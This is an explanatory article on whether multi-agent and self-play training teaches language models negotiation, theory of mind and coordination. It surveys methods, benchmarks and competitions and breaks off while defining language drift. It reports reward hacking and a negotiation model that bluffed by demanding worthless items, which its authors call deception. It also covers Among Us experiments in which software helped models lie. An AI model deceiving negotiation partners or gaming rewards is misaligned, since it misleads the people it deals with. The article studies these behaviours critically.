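# Do language models learn negotiation, theory of mind and coordination from training with other agents?

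## How agents learn from playing each other

Multi-agent training improves an artificial agent by having it act with or against other agents and rewarding it for the result. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, learned by playing itself, and AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength at chess and Go in the same way. More recently, researchers have applied the method to large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which first learn to predict the next word in huge amounts of text. They hope that a model which bargains, argues and cooperates thousands of times will get better at bargaining, at inferring what others believe, want or intend (known as theory of mind), and at coordinating with them, but worry that it will merely get used to the partner it trained with.

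### Turning a language model into a player

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so a game has to reach it as text. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, write the arrangement as

y = f(c, p)

where p describes the participant's role, c is the conversation so far, f is the model and y is the next utterance. A surrounding program adds everyone's utterances to the history and calls the model again. In a game with formal moves the reply has to contain one. In SPIRAL, a training system by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, the model writes out some reasoning followed by an action, and the game software picks out the action and updates the board. The rule by which an agent chooses its next action or message is its policy. Here the policy is the language model itself.

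*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that get a description of the game, their role and the history, and whose weights never change. These agents have not learned from playing each other, so any skill they show comes from the general ability of the underlying model. A strong model may play well on its first attempt, and any gain from training has to be measured against that level.

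Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, use one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning to change a model's weights. Two copies of the model play 500 games, and a program computes the average score. The researchers keep each player's side of the dialogue if that player scored above the average. They then fine-tune the model on the dialogues they kept, which makes it more likely to produce similar text, and repeat the process for up to ten rounds in total. In the basic version, the researchers never show the model an example of a good negotiation.

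Most other work uses policy gradients, which also learn from the bad games. For a reply y given in situation s, the weights move in proportion to

A × ∇ log π(y | s)

Here π(y | s) is the probability the policy gives the reply, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that reply more likely. A is the advantage, which is the agent's reward minus the reward it could have expected. If sellers in a bargaining game usually earn 6 points, a seller who earns 8 has an advantage of +2 and its replies become more likely, while a seller who earns 5 has an advantage of −1 and its replies become less likely. Liu and colleagues keep a separate running average of the reward for each game and role, because one role often has an edge over the other. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player wins more often, so a win by the first player is weaker evidence of good play.

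Researchers in this field often use two versions of this method. One is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO limits how much one batch of experience can change the policy. It divides the probability of each choice under the new weights by its probability under the old weights, and removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 1.2. A learned value function estimates the expected reward from each point, and this estimate is the baseline for the advantage.

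*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the value function. The model answers the same prompt many times (64 in that paper), and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarises the effect as making the model more like the correct answers and less like the others.

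GRPO needs comparable attempts at the same task. The participants in one conversation don't provide such attempts, because they have different roles and what one says affects how the others do. Jiang and colleagues therefore chose PPO.

### One score for a long conversation

Suppose a buyer opens badly, recovers with a good question in the fourth message and closes at a fair price. The training algorithm receives only the price, which doesn't show how much the opening, the question or the closing line contributed. In its basic form, the algorithm gives all three the same credit.

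The credit assignment problem, working out which actions led to the result, gets harder as tasks get longer. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, Zhang (2026) estimates that an answer to a school-level mathematics problem takes around 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). Tasks in which a model acts over many turns routinely take 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and agents in one software-engineering setup averaged about 64 turns. If one wrong move at turn 3 causes such an agent to fail, the dozens of correct moves after it receive the same penalty.

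Bargaining conversations are usually much shorter than that. Jiang and colleagues allowed each participant five turns. But the other party creates a separate difficulty. If the partner makes a careless concession, the reward goes up for everything the agent said before it, sensible or not. There is little research on this problem. Of the 56 core methods for assigning credit that Zhang collected, four deal with several agents.

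A common first step is to treat a whole reply, rather than a single token, as one action. SPIRAL and *Stratagem* (2026), another system that trains language models on games, both do this. Jiang and colleagues go further by calculating advantages in two stages. They first pass the final reward back from turn to turn to give each turn its own advantage. They then treat that advantage as a reward at the end of the turn and spread it over that turn's tokens. They did this because plain PPO treats the conversation as one extremely long sequence, and its estimates for individual tokens became too noisy for stable training.

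These are still estimates. To measure a particular message's effect, researchers would have to restore the exact situation before it, send a different message and see how the game ended. Zhang shows that this comparison identifies the effect, provided that everything else, including the partner's way of responding, stays the same. This is sometimes possible with a software partner, but not with a human, who cannot be returned to an earlier state.

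### The partner and the game

An agent's training partner matters at least as much as the training algorithm. In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself in the other roles. SPIRAL uses one set of weights for both sides, and the prompt specifies which side the model is playing. The opponent improves as the model does, so the games stay challenging without anyone designing harder ones.

A fixed opponent is one whose policy does not change while the agent learns. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that known and unchanging opponents can be treated as part of the environment, which makes the problem mathematically a single-agent one. Learning is then more stable, but the agent may learn to exploit a weakness in that one opponent and little else. Liu and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to prefer self-play.

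A mixed pool is a varied set of partners, some learning and some fixed. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) used a mixed pool to train small sequence models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. A learner played half its games with another learner and half with a simple fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The learner wasn't told who it was facing and had to infer this from the moves.

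The effects of these arrangements are easy to confuse. A model that bargains better after self-play might have improved just as much against a fixed opponent, and a more capable model might have bargained that well without extra training. Researchers can identify the cause only by changing one factor while holding the others constant.

Games differ too, in how far the players' interests agree. Liao and colleagues have a neat way of showing this with a single bargaining game. Say the agreed division is worth X points to one player and Y to the other. The first player's reward is

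R = X + λY

and the second player's is Y + λX. If a deal gives X = 6 and Y = 4, then with λ = 1 both players receive 10. This is a cooperative game: they share one score and have no reason to quarrel. With λ = −1 they receive +2 and −2, which makes it a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. With λ = 0 each player keeps the value of its own items, 6 and 4. That is a mixed-motive game. The players compete over who gets what, but they both lose if they fail to agree. Most real negotiation is of this last kind.

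### Why self-play works for chess and fails for traffic

Self-play became known for its success in two-player zero-sum games, and that success has a mathematical explanation. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium in one of these games, with an expected score of v for the agent. The opponent cannot gain by switching strategy, and since the opponent's gains are the agent's losses, no switch can push the agent's expected score below v. The agent can therefore expect to score at least v against any opponent, including programs and people it never trained with. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use this property to justify self-play in these games.

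In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each move with probability one third. It breaks even on average against every opponent, even one who always plays rock, so a player needs a different strategy to exploit weak opponents.

Even here, self-play has to reach the equilibrium first, and it may not. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays the best reply to its own latest strategy cycles from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that in games like this the average of the strategies over time converges while the current strategy keeps cycling, so testing only the final version of the agent is a mistake. For games without hidden information, such as chess, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that self-play provably converges. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a counterexample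 even for these games, though it depends on a player whose replies would be poor in some positions that actual play never reaches. The formal results in *Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also assume a game small enough to list every state and action in a table. Nobody can list every sentence a negotiator might say, so these results are encouraging for language models but not a guarantee.

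The argument fails outside two-player zero-sum games because it relied on the partner being unable to hurt the agent without hurting itself, relative to the equilibrium. This condition can fail with a third player. MacQueen and Wright describe a game in which two players may attack each other or a third, who can either defend or relax. If the first two attack each other, relaxing is an equilibrium strategy for the third. If both then attack the third instead, it suffers two losses at once, and neither attacker does worse than before. Even without a guarantee, programs trained by self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer poker. When interests partly agree, a game can also have many equilibria, some much worse for everybody than others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* adds that no procedure finds a Nash equilibrium in such games in general.

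Two drivers meeting on a road are a simple example of the cooperative case. They score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 otherwise. When many pairs of drivers train separately by self-play, each pair soon settles on a side and gets a perfect score of 1. Suppose a driver from one pair then meets a driver from another. If each pair settled on its side at random, the chance that both drivers learned "left" is 1/4 and the chance that both learned "right" is 1/4, so they average 0.5, the same as if each had chosen a side by tossing a coin.

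The first number, 1, is the self-play score: what agents earn with the partners they trained with. The second, 0.5, is the cross-play score: what they earn when agents trained or generated separately have to play together. Where the two roles differ, researchers try both assignments and take the mean. For two separately trained teams i and j, Hayler and colleagues define the cross-play score as

J(i, j) = ½ [ J(i in role 1, j in role 2) + J(j in role 1, i in role 2) ]

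where J on the right is the expected score of the pairing. "Keep left" is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to act together, which works only if all follow the same one. Cooperating with an unfamiliar partner, without practice or prior agreement on the task, goes by the name of zero-shot coordination.

The drop from 1 to 0.5 measures disagreement between training runs, not how well the drivers can drive on the left. If a share q of the pairs had settled on the left, the cross-play score would be q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.82 at q = 0.9 and 1 if every pair had chosen the same side. So anything that pushes all runs toward the same side, such as a road sign or a habit picked up from human text, closes the gap.

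Self-play can also teach agents conventions that fail with new partners. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) describe a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and are paid only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A pair trained through self-play settles on one of the nine and earns 1, but players from different pairs match only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Two strangers who thought about their situation would both choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out, and earn 0.9 every time. Self-play never teaches this, because a pair that trains together always earns more by agreeing on one of the other nine.

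Agents that learn by self-play can fail to coordinate with agents from other training runs, but this does not always happen. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of robots that learn by self-play to swerve left or right and then crash half the time with robots from other runs. Yet when *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) tested simulated drivers from five separate training runs, the drivers did about as well with those from other runs as with those from their own. A street map probably settles many of the choices that the swerving example leaves open. Results for language models that play without extra training have changed quickly. Hayler and colleagues found that leading models chose clashing conventions in very simple games, while Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues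 (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, got strong cross-play scores from newer models that write their policies as code and revise them after trial games.

### What would count as a skill

The more ambitious claims for multi-agent training concern emergent skills, which appear during training without being demonstrated or directly rewarded. Jiang and colleagues rewarded their model for, among other things, reaching its goal and keeping a good relationship with the other speaker. They found that empathy and willingness to compromise, which were not part of the reward, also improved. This is less surprising if the rewarded and unrewarded skills overlap, and an evaluator that gives points for a good relationship is likely to be giving some of them for empathy. The model had also been trained by imitation beforehand, which could have supplied examples of these skills.

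A model that starts to compromise after a few hundred rounds of bargaining may well have been able to compromise before training. *DeepSeekMath* compared a model before and after reinforcement learning by drawing many answers to each mathematics problem. Training made the most common answer correct more often, but it did not raise the chance that at least one of the answers was correct. It seems to have made the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce. That result comes from one small model on one kind of task.

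These experiments therefore first need to show that the skill appears at all. The trained model should do better than it did before training, and better than it would have if it had trained against a fixed opponent.

Even if training with other agents raises a model's score, the model may not have learned the intended skill. The higher score may come from a convention that only the training partner shares, or from reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A model may also pass written tests of theory of mind but not use what it infers when dealing with a particular partner.

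Agents trained with each other may not work well with people, who, like the driver from another pair, learned their conventions elsewhere. People also need to understand what the agent is saying, and Liao and colleagues point to earlier systems whose language drifted away from readable English as they trained with each other.

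## How theory of mind and coordination are measured

Psychologists test theory of mind in young children with short stories, and researchers have given the same stories to language models. In the best-known one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child or model is asked where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

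Sally will look for the marble in the basket, where she left it, because she didn't see Anne move it. To answer correctly, a child has to keep track of both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. Psychologists call this a false-belief test because the answer depends on a character's mistaken belief.

### Stories and questions

In 2023, Michal Kosinski and a team led by Sébastien Bubeck separately found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did remarkably well on false-belief stories, which suggested that theory of mind might have emerged without anyone aiming for it. *ToMBench* (2024) raises the possibility that the models were instead picking up on cues, like Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner.

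Versions of the Sally story appear all over the internet, so a model can answer "basket" because the story usually ends that way. A small change can expose this. If the basket and the box are made of clear glass, Sally can see the marble when she walks in, and the right answer becomes "box". Tomer Ullman made small changes like this in 2023, and models that passed the standard versions failed the altered ones. *FANToM* (2023) tested models on conversations instead of stories, with several kinds of question that all needed the same reasoning about who knew what. Models did poorly on these too.

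More recent results are mixed. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, scored only slightly above chance. Newer models do better. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues had models plant a belief in another character by moving objects and directing people around, rather than answer questions. Across 600 tasks, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time. It was the only one of six leading models to beat the human participants, but it was less robust than they were when the context changed.

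Studies of how models reach their answers haven't settled whether models have theory of mind. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that researchers have found internal representations of different characters' beliefs, and that these affect the models' performance. But Muchovej, Lee and colleagues found that models' social reasoning lacks key signs of a causal model of other minds, in which beliefs and desires produce actions.

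The same kind of test exists for negotiation. Kuru, Doğru and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Theory-of-Mind in Large Language Models Through Opponent Modeling*, showed models the offers one side had made and had them work out what that side wanted. The value of an offer o is

U(o) = Σ Wᵢ × Vᵢ(o)

where Wᵢ is how much the negotiator cares about issue i, such as price or delivery time, and Vᵢ(o) is how good the offer is on that issue. If a seller gives way on delivery again and again but never on price, the weight on price is probably high. The models recovered these weights well, in some cases better than standard statistical methods, without training for the task. But they only had to write the weights down. They didn't have to use them to get a better deal.

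### Predicting a partner and responding to it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that most theory of mind tests for language models share this weakness. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to a particular partner. The two usually go together in people, which is why we can learn something about a child from a question test. Riemer and colleagues argue that we should not assume they go together in a language model.

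They measure literal theory of mind by how often the model predicts the partner's next action correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, the reward the agent missed over T rounds:

regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is what the agent earned in round t, and r*ₜ is what it would have earned by playing the best reply to this partner.

In their main experiment, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An attentive player would notice the pattern after a few rounds and win nearly all the rest, for a regret close to 0 per round, compared with about 1 for a player who chose at random. For comparison, the researchers ran a simple learning program that keeps a table of how well each move has scored.

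| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

Llama-2 predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played hardly better than at random. The third column shows how much it lost by not using its predictions. A player that acts on a wrong prediction loses 1 or 2 points, 1.5 on average, so one that acted on its predictions and was wrong 3.2% of the time would lose only about 0.05 points a round.

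Even when the researchers told Llama-3 70B the opponent's actual next move, its regret was 0.24, three times that of the learning program, which wasn't told the move. Adding an instruction to maximise reward lowered the model's regret to 0.15, and also removing the payoff table from the prompt lowered it to 0.10. So part of the problem seems to have been reasoning over a long and cluttered prompt.

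DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, showed the opposite pattern. It played slightly better than the learning program but predicted its opponent badly when asked. Perhaps the model doesn't use the same reasoning to answer a separate question about the opponent as it does to choose its own move. It also played worse in some games against opponents that responded to its earlier moves. Its regret rose to 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors and reached 4.79 in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, compared with 0.25 for the learning program. In a game where both players want to match but prefer different options, it did better than the program with both kinds of partner.

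Riemer and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that an agent should simply play the equilibrium strategy. They accept this where every agent is an AI, but people and many programs play imperfectly, and an agent that ignores this does much worse than it could. Another objection is that prediction is enough when the model only advises a person who makes the decision. They agree that such uses exist, but note that the person would usually like a recommendation too.

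The most important objection for multi-agent training is that a little reinforcement learning would fix the problem. The researchers concede that it easily would in these games, but argue that developers rarely retrain a model for each user, so the model has to adapt during the conversation. Also, a model trained against an opponent that always plays rock can get its regret almost to zero just by learning to play paper. Low regret is therefore evidence of functional theory of mind only if the model didn't train with that partner.

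### How accurate is accurate enough?

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, take the argument further. Suppose that acting on a correct belief about a teammate gains 1 and acting on a wrong one gains ℓ, a negative number if it does harm. With accuracy a, the average benefit is

B = a + (1 − a)ℓ

which is zero when a = |ℓ| / (1 + |ℓ|). If a mistake costs as much as a success gains, the agent needs to be right more than half the time. If it costs four times as much, the agent needs to be right more than 80% of the time, and below that it would do better to ignore its beliefs about others. So no single score on a theory of mind test is good enough for every use.

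In a team it also matters whether agents make the same mistakes. Take two observers who each misread a teammate 20% of the time, in a task that fails only if both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, it fails 4% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, it fails 20% of the time. (In a task that fails if either is wrong, shared mistakes help: it fails 20% of the time instead of 36%.)

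Copies of one language model share mistakes. GPT-5.4-mini misread a teammate 32% of the time, compared with 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that three copies of the model all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%, while independent mistakes would have given 3.4% and 0.15%. Self-play produces a team of copies, so its members gain much less from checking each other's judgement than their individual accuracy suggests.

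### Competitions

In a game, only actions count, so a model can't do well by making good predictions without acting on them. *MINDGAMES* (2026), written by the organisers and participants, describes the largest such test so far, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025. Seventy-six teams entered 944 agents, which played 29,571 games.

Four games tested theory of mind and coordination. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide troops among battlefields over several rounds, so guessing the opponent's habits helps. In a three-player repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can talk before each decision. In Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue and a teammate has to work out which words on the board it refers to. Secret Mafia has two hidden killers among six players, and the others try to identify them through discussion and votes.

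The rankings reflected different things in different games. In Secret Mafia, the top-ranked agent in the division for small models made an error in 4 of its 130 games, while its opponents made errors in 129. An opponent's error ended 61 of the games. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a normal game. The agent won mostly by following the rules when its opponents broke them. The problem was milder in Codenames, where an illegal clue ended 39% of games. Colonel Blotto had relatively few errors. The prisoner's dilemma had no recorded errors, probably because each decision had only two options and the software replaced any invalid move with "cooperate".

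*MINDGAMES* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that a ranking measures robustness to other players' failures more than strategy if more than about 30% of games contain errors and the games that break off typically end before half their expected length.

A team called In2AI trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on the three games other than Mafia, against gradually harder opponents. It won the division with no limit on model size, ahead of GPT-5 working from prompts alone. This seems to support multi-agent training, though the margin over the runner-up was small (38.0 to 37.1 on the rating scale). The training also penalised invalid moves, and in Codenames the agent gave illegal clues in 4 of 69 games, against 17 for the next-ranked small model. The ranking doesn't show how much of the agent's success came from understanding opponents and how much from making fewer invalid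 moves.

Other teams had the problem that critics of training against fixed partners would predict. One team's agents learned to beat particular troop allocations in Colonel Blotto and ended up always defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. Another team gave up on self-play with PPO because its agent got worse. When a third added a memory-and-deduction layer to its Mafia agent, the win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. The rate rose to 45% after the team fine-tuned the model on examples from a stronger one, so that gain came from imitation rather than play.

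### Asking players what they believe

In *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Mirakhor (2026) asks agents for their beliefs while they play Among Us. In this game, crewmates do tasks around a spaceship while one or two impostors kill them off. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players talk and vote on whom to eject. Mirakhor asks for beliefs because an impostor can win by talking others out of their suspicions or by avoiding notice until time runs out, and the win alone doesn't show which happened.

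Before and after each discussion, every crewmate gives a probability that each other player is an impostor. Mirakhor computes eight measures from these answers and the game's record of events. One, detection, is how well crewmates identify the impostor, and another is how far the discussion shifts suspicion in the impostor's favour. The study covers 21 models and more than 8,700 games.

Crewmates' win-based ratings correlated strongly with their skill at detection (0.81). Impostors' ratings correlated only weakly with their skill at deception (0.22) and somewhat more with survival (0.47). When models played copies of themselves, all 21 had negative deception scores, which suggests that discussion usually hurt impostors more than it helped them. These results cast doubt on *Among Us* (2025), an earlier study of the same game that rated models by wins and concluded that leading models win more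 because they are better at deception.

Self-play makes win rates even less informative, because when one model plays both sides, its win rates as crewmate and as impostor must add up to 100%. A model that gets better at spotting impostors will therefore win less often as impostor, even if it lies as well as before.

Software heavily assisted the deception in Mirakhor's experiment. Without help, models playing impostors tended to confess or mention the scene of the crime, so the software gave them an alibi and a choice of three lies, and rejected statements that gave them away. The share of their statements containing a false alibi rose from 18% to 55%. The experiment therefore measures how well a model picks and defends a lie, not whether it would think of one.

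Mirakhor found that models' stated beliefs are well calibrated when different models play each other. About 30% of the players given a 30% chance of being an impostor are impostors, for example. The average error is below 0.02, but giving every player the same fixed probability would produce an error of only 0.022, so this is not a hard test. In self-play games, Mirakhor also compared the probabilities that models wrote down with those implied by their internal scores for possible answers, and the correlation was only 0.34. A model's belief may also have no effect on how it votes, even if the belief is well calibrated.

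Questioning an agent may also change how it plays, by making it think about something it might have ignored. MafiaScope, a tool described in *Confident at the moment of action* (2026), avoids this by asking its questions in a copy of the conversation after every public statement. The answers never enter the real game, and researchers can compare them with the agent's later votes.

### Do groups do more than their members?

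Researchers usually measure coordination by the agents' joint score. But agents can score well without coordinating if each acts sensibly on its own. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests whether a group's behaviour contains anything beyond the separate behaviour of its members.

In the main experiment, ten copies of GPT-4.1 each propose a number, and the total has to match a hidden target. The copies can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and they aren't told how many of them there are. The only feedback after each round is whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target. The group does better if some copies make large adjustments and others hold steady.

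Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a lamp lights up only if the coins differ. One coin tells you nothing about the lamp, while both together tell you everything. One of Riedl's measures is

S = I(Vₜ ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ ; Vₜ₊₁)

where Vₜ is how far the group's total was from the target in round t, Xₖ,ₜ is agent k's guess (adjusted for its equal share of the target), and I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about another. If S is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the individual guesses do, even when you add up what each guess tells you. The measure is conservative in one respect. If several agents carry the same information, the sum counts it several times, and S can be negative despite real synergy.

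Small samples can produce apparent synergy by chance, so Riedl compares each result with shuffled data. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess. Another shifts the agents' guesses in time relative to one another, which keeps each agent's own pattern but breaks any alignment between agents. The evidence for synergy was very strong when pooled over 600 groups, but only about 3.5% of single groups passed the usual 5% significance threshold, which is no more than chance would give.

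Riedl also varied the prompt. Some groups got only the rules, some got a different personality for each agent, and some got personalities plus an instruction to think about what the others might do. Agents given this instruction took on more distinct and stable roles. The guesses of any three agents predicted the group's next error only in these groups. Pairs of agents accounted for nearly all of that predictive power, so there was little sign of more complicated teamwork.

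Yet the groups of GPT-4.1 agents did not succeed significantly more often with the theory of mind prompt. A further analysis suggested that the prompt might help a little by increasing synergy, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). Three other models did succeed more often with personalities and the theory of mind prompt. Llama-3.1-8B mostly failed whatever the prompt, and Qwen3 agents sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about the group's feedback. None of these agents had trained together. If one sentence in a prompt can produce distinct roles and aligned behaviour, finding them in a group after multi-agent training doesn't show that the training taught them.

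*Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) examines what agents tell each other. Two simulated robots start in different rooms of a house and have to do chores together. Each robot's score is the share of objects it mentions that are new to its partner, minus the share of all the objects it knows about that would be new. If those shares are 50% and 30%, the score is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. A positive score means the robot tends to pass on what its partner lacks.

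Letting the two robots talk reduced how often both chose the same action on the same object by 41 to 93 percentage points, depending on the setup. However, they completed fewer chores than robots that couldn't talk, so the rate of these clashes is an incomplete measure of coordination.

### Five checks on a claim of skill

These results suggest five things to check when researchers report that a model learned negotiation, theory of mind or coordination from training with other agents.

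1. The model does well with an unfamiliar partner. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25, Mirakhor tested one method whose agents scored 23.9 with their training partners and 3.1 with agents from other runs of the same method. It is best if the new partner also comes from a different model or training method, since separate runs of one method can share habits.

2. It copes with an altered task. The most useful alterations keep the story familiar but change the right answer, as the glass box does. In a bargaining game, researchers could swap which items are valuable, or give the other side priorities that never came up in training.

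3. Changing its stated belief changes its action. If an agent writes that the other side wants the books, researchers can replace "books" with "hats" and let it continue. Its next offer should change to suit. If it stays the same, the agent wasn't using the belief, however accurate it was.

4. It does better than a control trained without other agents. The control should start from the same model and get a similar amount of training, for example on reasoning problems. DeepSeek-R1's play against simple opponents shows how far training in reasoning can go, and a model can learn to make legal moves without any partner. A second control trained against a fixed opponent would show whether it matters that the partner learns too.

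5. It holds up against a stronger model that had no such training. If a newer model does as well from a prompt, the training has at best made a small model cheaper to use for that task. In2AI's narrow win over GPT-5 passes this check for three games, against a model from 2025. The comparison is less clear-cut with commercial models, because their developers seldom say whether they trained them with other agents.

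## Dividing items in Deal or No Deal

Several of these checks are possible in Deal or No Deal, a game in which two players negotiate in plain English over how to divide books, hats and balls. Researchers have trained a small neural network and a large language model on the game and tested both with people.

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) introduced a game in which two players negotiate how to divide five to seven items. Each player has a private point value for each type of item. The whole pile is worth 10 points to each player, every type is worth something to at least one of them, and at least one type is worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. When one player ends the conversation, each separately writes down the deal. Both score zero if the two versions conflict, or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

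Liao and colleagues kept most of these rules. In their version, each player privately submits a list of the items it will take, and the two lists must add up to the whole pile.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls. Player A values a book at 1, the hat at 5 and a ball at 1. Player B values a book at 2, the hat at 0 and a ball at 2. The pile is worth 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 to A and 4 + 0 + 6 = 10 to B.

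If A takes the hat and B takes the rest, A scores 5 and B scores 10. Each player's reward is its own score plus λ times the other's. With λ = 1 both players receive 5 + 10 = 15. With λ = 0 they keep their own scores, 5 and 10. With λ = −1, A receives 5 − 10 = −5 and B receives 10 − 5 = 5. Here are the rewards for A and B under that deal and three other outcomes:

| Outcome | λ = 1 | λ = 0 | λ = −1 |
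| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A takes the hat, B the rest | 15 and 15 | 5 and 10 | −5 and 5 |
| A takes the hat and balls, B the books | 12 and 12 | 8 and 4 | 4 and −4 |
| A takes the books and balls, B the hat | 5 and 5 | 5 and 0 | 5 and −5 |
| No deal | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The first two deals are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other deal gives one player more points without giving the other fewer. The third is not, because B could give A the hat, which is worth nothing to B, and A would gain 5 points.

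With λ = 1, the players only have to find out who values what, and the first deal is the best available. With λ = 0, they also have to haggle, since A prefers the second deal and B prefers the first. B might pretend to want the hat and then "give it up" in return for the balls. With λ = −1, one player always does better by refusing any deal, because no division of these six items gives the players equal points.

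### Bargaining with a pushover

Lewis and colleagues paid online workers to play the game with each other and collected 5,808 dialogues. They trained a small neural network from scratch to imitate these dialogues, and it learned to write fluent English but gave in too easily. They then improved it with reinforcement learning, using the points it won as the reward. Its partner during this stage was a fixed copy of the network trained only to imitate, although the paper calls this self-play.

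They also tried a way of planning ahead that needed no further training. Before each message, the model drafted ten candidates, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best expected score. In these results a failed negotiation counts as zero:

| Model | Score against the imitator | Score with people | People's own score | Agreement with people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
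| Imitator | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reinforcement learning raised the model's score against its training partner from 5.4 to 7.1, but lowered its score with people from 4.7 to 4.3. Models that were trained to maximize reward, or that planned for it, tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. This worked on a model trained to imitate people, which gave in easily, but real people often walked away, even though they lost points too.

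The paper states that agents trained by reinforcement learning outperform imitators in negotiations with people. They did score higher on average when a deal was reached (6.4 points against 6.2), but not when failed negotiations are included. *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's announcement of the work, described the model that used both methods as matching human negotiators. The model scored slightly higher than they did, but 43% of its negotiations with people failed.

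The models also learned a kind of bluff. In one game, two hats were worth 5 points each to the model, and four books and a ball were worth nothing. The model asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it gave up the books, took the hats, and scored the full 10 points. Nobody had programmed this, and the people in the training dialogues were generally honest.

Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases in which the model asked for items that were worthless to it and then gave them up. They call this deception, but they don't say how often it happened. A model that asks for nearly everything and then backs down would do the same. The evidence of deception would be stronger if the model asked for worthless items more often when the other player was likely to believe it wanted them.

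### Drifting away from English

Lewis and colleagues kept the partner fixed because updating both models made their messages diverge from human language. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) gives the example "i i can i i i everything else", which meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest.

Kahn explains that Facebook's researchers changed the bots' training because they wanted models that could bargain with people. They kept the partner model fixed and made one update on human dialogues after every four updates by reinforcement learning. Newspapers instead reported that Facebook had shut down the bots after they invented a language, and many suggested that the company was afraid of them.

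This problem is known as language drift. The reward depends only on the deal, so it doesn't favour English over any other code that both models can follow. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define the drift of a model π as

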